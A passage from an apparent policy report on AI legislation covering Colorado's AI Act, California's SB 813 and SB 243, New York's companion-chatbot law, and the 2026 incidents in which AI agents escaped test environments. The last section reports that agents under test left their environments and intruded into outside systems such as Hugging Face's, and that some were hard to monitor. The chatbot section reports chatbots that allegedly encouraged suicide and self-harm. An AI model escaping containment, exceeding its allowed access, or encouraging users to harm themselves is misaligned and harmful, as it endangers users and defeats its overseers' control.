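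The version that the Senate passed in January 2026 would also have created a state commission on AI safety standards. The final text dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. Some of the changes may have come after 16 July, but they don't look like a response to an intrusion by AI agents. The final law states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. A legislature alarmed by the intrusion would have had more reason to make the assessments compulsory.

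The legislative calendar also explains the date better. California's two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, and any bill not passed by then would have failed. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that SB 813 passed on 30 August, a normal time for a contested bill to pass in an election year.

The best evidence for some influence comes from McNerney. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he said that people had learned "just this week" that powerful systems working with AI agents threatened humanity. But he did not name the Hugging Face intrusion, and in the same statement he traced the law to the experts' 2025 report. As a politician celebrating a new law, he also had good reason to connect it to the week's news.

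News about AI agents may have led Newsom to sign SB 813 sooner. He signed it ten days after it passed, compared with 16 days for SB 53, and three weeks before the 30 September deadline. But he may have moved quickly because he had no doubts about a voluntary scheme. The intrusion is therefore at most a possible influence on when he signed, not the trigger for either law.

SB 813 may be most useful in Illinois. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to have both the safety expertise and the independence that Illinois requires of auditors, and California's designations could help developers find those firms. But the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. If the agency takes that long, companies will have to choose their first auditors without its help.

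## Colorado's AI Act and its moving start date

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to a small number of large developers. Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered the much larger group of companies that make or use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Colorado enacted it in May 2024, and its requirements were due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Then, less than seven weeks before that date, they replaced the law with a weaker one that starts on 1 January 2027.

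### Duties under the 2024 law

The law distinguished developers, which make or sell an AI system, from deployers, which use it to make decisions about people. Both had to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including cases where a system put people of a particular race or sex at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. If a hiring system rejected far more women than men for no good reason, the state could have pursued both the employer and the company that sold the system.

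Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) lists the work needed to comply with the Act, including impact assessments, risk management policies, notices to consumers and detailed disclosures to the state attorney general. Much of this would take a company months, so the start date mattered long before it arrived.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law but called for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review, 2026). Companies therefore had a reason from the beginning to put off preparing, since the requirements might change.

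### A failed amendment and a new date

Legislators tried to amend the law in the spring of 2025 but could not agree. The law was still about nine months from taking effect, and the failure did little harm to either side at that point. Consumer groups kept a strong law. Developers and deployers still didn't know which duties to prepare for, but they could hope for more favorable amendments later in the year.

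The next attempt came at a special session in August 2025, just over five months before the law was due to take effect. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 25B-004 as a full rewrite that would have kept the February date. A hearing record from the Colorado General Assembly (2025) shows that AARP, which represents older Americans, testified in favour. But according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the act that Polis signed on 28 August only delayed the start date by five months, to 30 June 2026. It kept the title "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems". The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 3.

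A new date was easier to agree on than a new text because neither side had to concede anything about the law's duties. Developers and deployers gained time, and consumer groups kept the strong version of the law. Applicants, tenants and borrowers lost the most, since the law would otherwise have protected them from February. Companies that had already paid for impact assessments also lost, because competitors that had not could now put off the expense.

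Public bodies also benefited from the extra time, because the law came to cover more of their systems than expected. When it passed, legislative staff assumed that it would not cover any existing state computer system, because most of those systems follow rules that people have programmed. Software companies then added generative AI to many of their ordinary products. In *SB 26-189*, a cost estimate by nonpartisan legislative staff, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) report that the state's technology office had to catalogue these products, assess their risks and work towards compliance. Agencies therefore had more work than anyone had budgeted for, although the law's text had not changed.

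### The working group and the lawsuit

Polis convened a working group in autumn 2025 to draft a compromise between business and consumer interests. The Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) says the group worked for six months and that the eventual bill adopted many of its recommendations.

Before legislators introduced that bill, Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the suit suggested growing concern that the law would start before it was amended. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between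 groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

Three days later a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, suspended enforcement in a two-page *Minute Order* (2026). Some accounts describe this as the court blocking the law, but Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed to it and the judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. Under the order:

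- xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state finally adopts rules under the law or its replacement.
- The attorney general cannot investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

Under the second point, the attorney general cannot pursue a company for breaking the law during this period, even after enforcement begins. The order also covers any replacement that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session, including the 2026 law.

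Developers and deployers gained from the suspension, and Weiser avoided the cost of defending a law that legislators were about to replace. Chung wrote that the suspension "does not negatively impact nonparties". That is hard to accept for the period after the duties start, because a person whom a lender's software wrongly rejects is not a party to the case, and the lender will have less reason to follow the law.

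### What the 2026 law kept

Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to automated decision-making technology, defined as technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person. The output must also "materially influence" an important decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law keeps some duties to inform people but drops the main duties to prevent harm.

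| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments and risk management policies | Required | Dropped |
| Developer's information for deployers | Required | Required, including known limitations and notice of important updates |
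| Notice to the person | Required | Required before use; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 |

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the company 60 days to do so before taking action. Under a sunset clause, this 60-day requirement expires on 1 January 2030, as does the requirement for the attorney general to report on enforcement each year. The reports begin in January 2028, so legislators will receive only two unless they renew the reporting requirement.

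The signed text is less clear about whether the 2024 law applied in the second half of 2026. All but a few provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, that includes the repeal of the 2024 law, so the old duties would have started on 30 June 2026. This may be a drafting mistake, since DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the old law as replaced before its effective date. Either way, the court order protected companies from enforcement by the attorney general.

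### Who gained from the rewrite

Developers gained the most because they no longer have to show that they tried to prevent discrimination. They can still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, but only if a deployer used the system as the developer intended and the system influenced the decision.

The changes are more mixed for small deployers. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new law dropped both the small-business exemption and the legal protection for companies that followed a recognised risk management framework. This probably burdens small companies less than it appears to, because the old exemption mainly spared them assessments and policies that the new law doesn't require from anyone. But a small landlord who uses tenant-screening software must still give notices, keep records for three years and arrange human reviews.

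In May, legislative staff expected state agencies to have to comply with the law. By October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the attorney general's department had concluded that it did not apply to state and local governments. The technology office's preparations may still be useful, but agencies that waited would have avoided some work. If the department is right, people who apply for public benefits have weaker protection when a government system makes the decision.

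Consumer and labour groups were divided over the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), which records the Senate hearing on 5 May, lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition, the teachers' union and the Colorado Technology Association as supporters. Consumer Reports, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and two labour organisations asked for amendments. The record lists nobody who opposed the bill outright.

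### Why the deadline produced a deal

The attempts to revise the law produced more as the start date came closer.

| Attempt | Time left before the duties started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | About nine months | No agreement |
| August 2025 | Five months | A later date, with the same duties |
| May 2026 | Less than seven weeks | A new law and a later date |

Businesses had objected to the law since 2024, but their objections did not force a decision. While the start date was far off, companies could wait for better terms without paying for compliance, and consumer groups had no reason to give up duties that were already law. By the spring of 2026, companies had to pay for assessments soon or risk breaking the law.

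Consumer groups had less time pressure of this kind, but having no deal had become worse for them. The August session had shown that legislators who couldn't agree on the duties would postpone them, which gave consumers nothing. After 27 April, the original law was also unenforceable for an unknown period. Some advocates may have backed the bill because they preferred a weaker law with broad support to a strong one that might never apply. This is an inference from the timing, because the hearing record doesn't give their reasons.

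The end of the legislative session in mid-May added to the pressure, because without a deal by then, legislators would have needed another special session before 30 June. But that deadline alone cannot explain the deal, since the 2025 session also ended in May without one.

### Testing the trigger

The August postponement is the simplest case for the four-question test. Legislators had known about the February date for more than a year before they drafted the bill. The act's official text names that date and only replaces it with a later one. Legislators would have had no reason to pass it in August 2025 if the duties had been due to start in 2028. The approaching start date was therefore the trigger, as it probably was when the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

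The federal lawsuit is the main alternative explanation for the 2026 rewrite. The new law dropped the duty that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked, and legislators introduced the bill only a week after the department intervened. But the working group had started months before xAI sued, and Polis had wanted changes since 2024. The court order mentions possible replacement legislation, so the parties evidently knew before 1 May that a bill might be coming.

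The signed text does not name a trigger and its content fits both candidates, so it doesn't help decide between them. On the fourth question, the failure in spring 2025 is a useful comparison because Colorado had the same governor and many of the same complaints but a more distant deadline. The comparison is imperfect because there was no working group or lawsuit then. The application date remains the most likely trigger for a new law in May 2026, while the working group better explains its content. The lawsuit may have made supporters of the old law more willing to compromise.

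The bill went from introduction to signature in 13 days, and legislators set it to apply seven and a half months after signature.

### Whether companies believe the next date

Each postponement gives companies more reason to doubt the next deadline. Suppose preparing on time costs a company *C*, being caught unprepared costs it *L*, and it thinks the date will hold with probability *p*. If a postponement would make the preparation worthless, the company should prepare only when *pL* > *C*. With *C* at $100,000 and *L* at $150,000, it should prepare only if *p* is above two thirds. If a promise of lenient enforcement reduces *L* to $110,000, that threshold rises to about 91%.

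In practice some early work keeps its value, so these figures overstate the case for waiting. But companies in Colorado have now seen the date move twice, and the court order has made it less risky to be unprepared. If many of them wait, they will have a stronger argument for another delay, because many businesses won't be ready.

Business groups made that argument in October 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date their duties take effect. The attorney general's department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted, and Crenshaw objected that such a statement would not bind the department later. On the consumer side, the privacy organisation EPIC and two other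 groups called for stronger rules.

The request for more time was fairly reasonable. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department adopted the rules on 19 November, only six weeks before the law was due to start. The department still kept the January date, which should make that date somewhat more credible.

Enforcement is less certain. If the court counts from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to ask for an injunction, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that it may not file. The order doesn't specify what happens in that case. If xAI does file, the attorney general will have to wait for a ruling, which has no deadline.

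## Deaths linked to chatbots and the laws that followed

Colorado's legislators acted because a deadline was approaching. New York and California faced no such deadline when they passed laws in 2025 on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Both states acted after a mother sued over her son's suicide. The lawsuit explains the timing of the laws well but explains less of their content. For example, California's bill became weaker just after a second family sued.

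### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, summarises her allegations that Sewell became isolated, had highly sexualised conversations with the chatbot, and told it about his suicidal thoughts. In December the parents of a 17-year-old in Texas also sued, alleging that chatbots on the same service had encouraged their son to harm himself.

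Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on methods, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility. When California passed its law, no court had decided whether a chatbot caused either death.

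Hardly anyone outside the families knew at first that a chatbot might be involved, so neither death was a focusing event in Birkland's sense on the day it happened. The lawsuits made the harm public on a known date, with a named victim and a record of the conversations. The first lag therefore starts with the Setzer lawsuit rather than his death almost eight months earlier.

### New York's budget provision

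New York acted first. On 14 January 2025, twelve weeks after the Setzer lawsuit, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2025) welcomed Governor Hochul's plan for safety features in AI companions. The legislature passed the plan as part of the state budget, and AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* dates its enactment to 9 May.

New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). Operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, with a maximum penalty of $15,000 a day (Fenwick, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

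The lawsuit probably explains why Hochul took up the subject that January, but some of the ideas were older. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, Senator Kristen Gonzalez traced the provisions to two bills first introduced in the 2024 session, which normally ends in June. She also cited recent news stories of harm. The annual budget helped with the timing too, because legislators have to pass it. A bill that had to pass later helped the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images in the same way.

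### What California's SB 243 requires

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, and most of its duties began on 1 January 2026. The table matches the duties in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with the harms that legislative analyses cited. The dates come from the marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025).

| Duty in the final law | Alleged or reported harm | When it entered the bill |
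|---|---|---|
| Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referral to a crisis service | Sewell Setzer confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot; ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam Raine on methods | 24 March 2025, reworded 4 September |
| Disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled | A Belgian man reportedly came to believe a chatbot was a real person | January 2025, narrowed 4 September |
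| Remind known minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break | Isolation and dependence in the Florida and Texas cases | 28 March for all users, limited to minors 4 September |
| Take reasonable measures against sexual images, and against telling known minors to engage in sexual conduct | Sexualised conversations alleged in the Setzer lawsuit | 4 September |
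| Report crisis referrals and protocols to the state each year, from July 2027 | Little public data on how often users express suicidal thoughts | January 2025, changed several times |

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explains that a missing notice alone would not be enough to sue, because the user must have suffered real harm.

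SB 243 fits the Setzer case more clearly than the Raine case, because Character.AI sells companionship, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people also treat as a friend. The law covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The industry group TechNet complained that this definition would cover general-purpose models. In its 2026 analysis, the Assembly privacy committee agreed that ChatGPT can be a companion chatbot, but courts may have to settle the question.

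### How the bill changed after each case

Padilla's first version was mainly about addictive design. It would have stopped chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back, and would have required regular outside audits. It would also have required reports on suicidal thoughts among minors, but not a protocol for responding to them, and it gave families no right to sue.

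Padilla added both on 24 March, five months after the Setzer lawsuit. The death in Florida may explain why California had a bill at all, but the wording of the bill's most important duty, the protocol, probably came from New York. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025) shows that legislators there had introduced a bill eleven days earlier to ban AI companions that lacked "a protocol for addressing possible suicidal ideation or self-harm expressed by a user". California's amendment used nearly the same words, and its provision on crisis referrals closely resembles the one New York enacted.

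The next few amendments strengthened the bill. On 28 March, Padilla extended it from minors to users of all ages, and in July he added requirements that auditors be independent and that operators publish a summary of each audit.

The Raine family sued on 26 August. Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about the case, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. On 4 September, nine days after the lawsuit, the Assembly amended the bill again. One change that fits the new allegations well required the protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content, where earlier versions covered only what the user said. The Assembly also added the duty on sexual content, although the allegation about such content had been public for more than ten months.

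Most of the other changes weakened the bill. The Assembly removed the audits and the limit on addictive rewards, exempted some video-game bots and smart speakers, and delayed the reports until July 2027. Operators no longer had to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) says the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) cites the Raine case, but also quotes a letter in which the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support because the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". Common Sense Media, which had endorsed the bill in February, was no longer on the official list of supporters by September.

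Free speech law probably explains part of this retreat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the limit on rewards restricted speech without a strong enough reason. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had similar doubts about the reporting requirement, because a federal appeals court had blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that Padilla himself raised possible constitutional problems at a July hearing. These objections predated the Raine lawsuit and remained despite the publicity.

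The Senate passed the June version 28 to 5 and the final version 33 to 3. The five extra votes may have come from publicity about Adam Raine, the weaker text, or both, and the vote counts don't show which.

Federal attention came too late to affect the bill's wording. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies on 11 September, the day the California Senate gave final approval. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate subcommittee five days later. Both events may have made it harder for Newsom to veto the bill.

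| Lag | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer lawsuit to proposal | 12 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Proposal to enactment | 16 weeks | 37 weeks |
| Enactment to application | 26 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Total | 54 weeks | 62 weeks |

The Setzer lawsuit is a likely trigger for SB 243. It came before the bill, Padilla cited Setzer's death in his statement for every committee, and the bill's duties address many of the lawsuit's allegations. Without the lawsuit, California might still have copied New York's law eventually, though New York was reacting partly to news of harm too. The Raine lawsuit can't have been the trigger, because the bill had already passed the Senate and two Assembly committees when that suit was filed.

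### Why these cases moved legislators

A named victim may have influenced legislators more than any statistic. Psychologists use the term identifiable victim effect for people's tendency to help a specific person more readily than an anonymous group. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found it in a 2007 study of charitable donations, but a later replication did not. Even if the effect holds for donations, it may not hold for legislative votes, so it is a plausible but unestablished explanation for the laws.

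An earlier death in Belgium drew a weaker response. Newspapers reported in March 2023 that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him to. California's analysts later cited his death, but Padilla introduced his bill 22 months after those reports and 14 weeks after the Setzer lawsuit. The Belgian was an adult, the press did not give his full name, and he lived in another country. Any of these differences could explain the weaker response, as could the growth in chatbot use between the two cases.

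Sewell Setzer's mother, Garcia, also campaigned for the bill. She testified at several hearings and joined Padilla at a press conference in July 2025 (StateScoop, 2025). A grieving mother can describe the harm in a way that a policy analyst can't, and few legislators want to argue with her in public. At the panel Bracy reported on, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and predicted that more incidents would lead to more regulation.

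Child safety also attracts support from both parties. All seven sponsors of SB 243 were Democrats, but the Assembly passed it 59 to 1. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors.

Legislators could also build on existing laws. A 2018 California law required bots to identify themselves if they were meant to deceive people in sales or elections. Legal challenges had blocked the state's laws on addictive social media feeds and on the design of websites for children. Those two laws gave Padilla ideas for the bill, but they also gave his opponents reasons to narrow it.

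The best evidence that modest costs mattered is the veto of a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred many companion chatbots for children. Bloomberg Government's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reports that AB 1064 and SB 243 cleared the legislature on the same day. Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, objecting that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. The deaths and the public pressure were the same for both bills, so they can't explain why only the milder one became law. Newsom had treated bills on frontier models similarly, vetoing SB 1047 and signing SB 53.

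### China's rules on human-like AI services

China regulated similar services without a comparable campaign by parents. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. It also required services to remind users to pause once they had been on for two hours without a break, an hour sooner than California's reminder for minors.

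The draft's first article lists general aims, including the healthy development of these services, national security and the protection of people's rights, but does not mention any deaths. The American lawsuits were already widely known, so they may have influenced the drafters. It is unclear whether an incident in China did. But the regulator had been issuing rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI since 2022, and human-like services were an obvious next subject.

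So an incident is at most a possible trigger for the Chinese rules. If no incident was needed, this kind of regulation can happen without named victims and campaigning parents. They may matter more where a bill must win votes than where a regulator can write the rules itself.

### Can a narrow law grow?

SB 243 is open to a common objection to laws passed after a tragedy, which is that they address the last case and miss wider risks. The Assembly privacy committee's 2026 analysis cites reports of dozens of patients who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, which tend to agree with whatever a user believes. A crisis referral does little for someone who has become convinced of a conspiracy but is not suicidal. The limit on addictive rewards might have reduced this risk by shortening conversations, but the Assembly had removed it.

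New York's law has a similar gap. Its protocol covers only suicide and self-harm, although the Assembly bill of March 2025 also covered users who talked about harming others physically or financially. Harm to others was at issue in the Texas case, where a chatbot had allegedly suggested that killing one's parents could be an acceptable response to limits on screen time.

Supporters of narrow laws can reply that a modest law is better than a broad bill that fails, and that legislators can widen it later. Padilla called SB 243 a "bedrock for further regulation", and within days of the law taking effect he was already amending a follow-up bill, SB 300. SB 300 would require operators to prevent sexually explicit exchanges with minors, while SB 243 requires only reasonable measures and mostly covers images. The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0, and an Assembly committee considered it in July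 2026. In New York, Hochul proposed in January 2026 to disable certain chatbot features for children, according to Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026).

Business groups called SB 300 premature because nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice. That is reasonable, but in 2025 the Assembly delayed the first annual reports until July 2027, which has made it harder to show that SB 243 needs strengthening.

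The reply is only partly convincing, because both proposals strengthen protection for children and neither addresses delusions or dependence among adults. SB 300 also would not restore the audits or the limit on addictive rewards. Legislators seem willing to extend a narrow law, but so far mostly to protect children, whose deaths prompted it.

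## The AI agent intrusions of summer 2026 and what governments did

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, a very different kind of harm from the teenagers' deaths that preceded the chatbot laws. The break-in was the first large test of whether an incident involving the most capable models changes the rules for their developers. By early December governments had introduced bills, opened inquiries and sent the companies formal questions, but neither the EU nor Congress had adopted a binding rule in response.

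### The incidents

In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, left its test environment and intruded into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Google reported on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Meta made a similar disclosure, and an AI agent gained access to an Australian government portal.

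The Hugging Face intrusion was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it harmed companies, so there was no bereaved parent to testify, as Megan Garcia did in California.

### The official responses

| Kind of response | Date in 2026 | Response | Connection to the intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | None | None from the EU or Congress | |
| Bill | 21 July | Secure AI Development Act | Introduced on the day OpenAI came forward |
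| Bill | 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Sponsors cite the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Bill | 23 July | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sponsors had published a draft on 4 June |
| Planned bill | 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act announced | Sponsors cite the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Inquiry | September | Senator Josh Hawley investigates OpenAI | Concerns the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Federal Trade Commission investigates AI companies | Reportedly began before OpenAI came forward |
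| Existing power | Late August | European Commission's first requests for information | Uncertain, since the power began on a scheduled date |
| Existing power | 6 November | European Commission's further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Ask about the incidents directly |
| Voluntary accord | 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Uncertain |

Australia also held hearings. California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, but legislators had introduced both long before the intrusion.

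Several of these responses came after the disclosure without clearly resulting from it. For example, an official confirmed the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry to Reuters ten weeks after OpenAI came forward, but Axios reported that the inquiry had started before the disclosure. The intrusion therefore can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have changed what the agency is looking for.

### Two bills introduced on the same day

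Members of the House introduced both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure and two days after OpenAI's. But the bills have different histories.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, based the FRONTIER Act on the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released on 4 June. That draft already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The intrusion therefore doesn't explain why the sponsors wrote the bill or what it mainly requires. It may have encouraged them to introduce the bill that week, but they also had reason to split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills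 Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would use the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the three state laws. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, notes that officials could adjust the thresholds by rule as technology changed, without returning to Congress. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would oversee developers and license their auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could matter for models still in testing, since it covers development as well as release.

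The intrusion more plausibly prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the Hugging Face case when they announced the bill. It would require developers to be able to stop their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But two days is very little time to write such a bill, so the sponsors may have begun before OpenAI came forward. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, they also cited Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which the Commerce Department had restricted in June because of their hacking abilities.

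The sponsors' statement is stronger evidence that the intrusion prompted the bill than the bill's content is. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems offered to others. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the case its sponsors used to justify it.

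A bill that addressed the July intrusion more directly would cover internal tests and require developers to contain the models they are testing. The sponsors may have left testing out so that companies could keep looking for dangerous behaviour without reporting every alarming result. That is a good reason to exempt tests that stay inside their environment, but not tests that damage somebody else's system.

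The other two bills in the table would impose lighter duties or none. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, but incident reporting would be voluntary. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines on tracking and controlling agents.

### Why the Commission could act in August

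Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the European Commission had used its enforcement powers under the AI Act for the first time that week, less than six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. Mondaq dates the Commission's requests to AI developers for details of their security practices to 29 August, which is hard to reconcile with press reports three days earlier.

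The Commission could move this quickly because Parliament and the Council had legislated in 2024 for its powers over providers of general-purpose models to start on 2 August 2026. The providers' duties had applied since August 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic were already bound by them when their agents broke out.

The AI Office had also had time to prepare. The European Commission says that technical discussions with providers began in 2025 and that it set up staff and procedures for August 2026. If the intrusion had happened a year earlier, the office could have asked for information but not compelled anyone to provide it. If the Commission had agreed to the two-year pause that European companies requested in 2025, it might have had nothing to enforce when the intrusion happened.

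The Commission sent its August requests to more than 30 companies. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secured their models, used outside testers and monitored models after release. The Commission asked many other companies about copyright and missing summaries of their training data. The requests are binding, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores one or gives misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, it can then evaluate the company's model.

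The intrusion probably did not trigger these requests. The Commission had new powers and would probably have used them soon anyway, and copyright summaries have nothing to do with escaped agents. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported on 31 July that the AI Office was expected to begin with widespread problems such as safety and security. This is only weak evidence that the scheduled date was the trigger, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already made their disclosures, which may have influenced the expectation. The intrusion could have made security a higher priority, or led the Commission to send the requests in August instead of September.

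### The questions about the incidents

The Commission's later questions are easier to attribute to the incidents, because nobody would have asked them otherwise. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which of them had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

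These questions, however, came 16 weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The Commission was quick to use its general powers but much slower to ask formally for a full account of what had happened. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, dates the questions about the incidents to October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that they had gone out the previous Friday, and her account seems safer to rely on for that set of questions. There may have been an earlier round, since *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that the AI Office had already sent both companies requests because the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

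Virkkunen also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture because it had learned of some cases from the press and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Soares reports that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, which is one reason to require them to monitor agents during tests and to let outsiders check the records.

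Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open a formal investigation into both companies that month or in January, though a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. An investigation would enforce the existing rules, so it would not count as a rule change even if it ended in a large fine.
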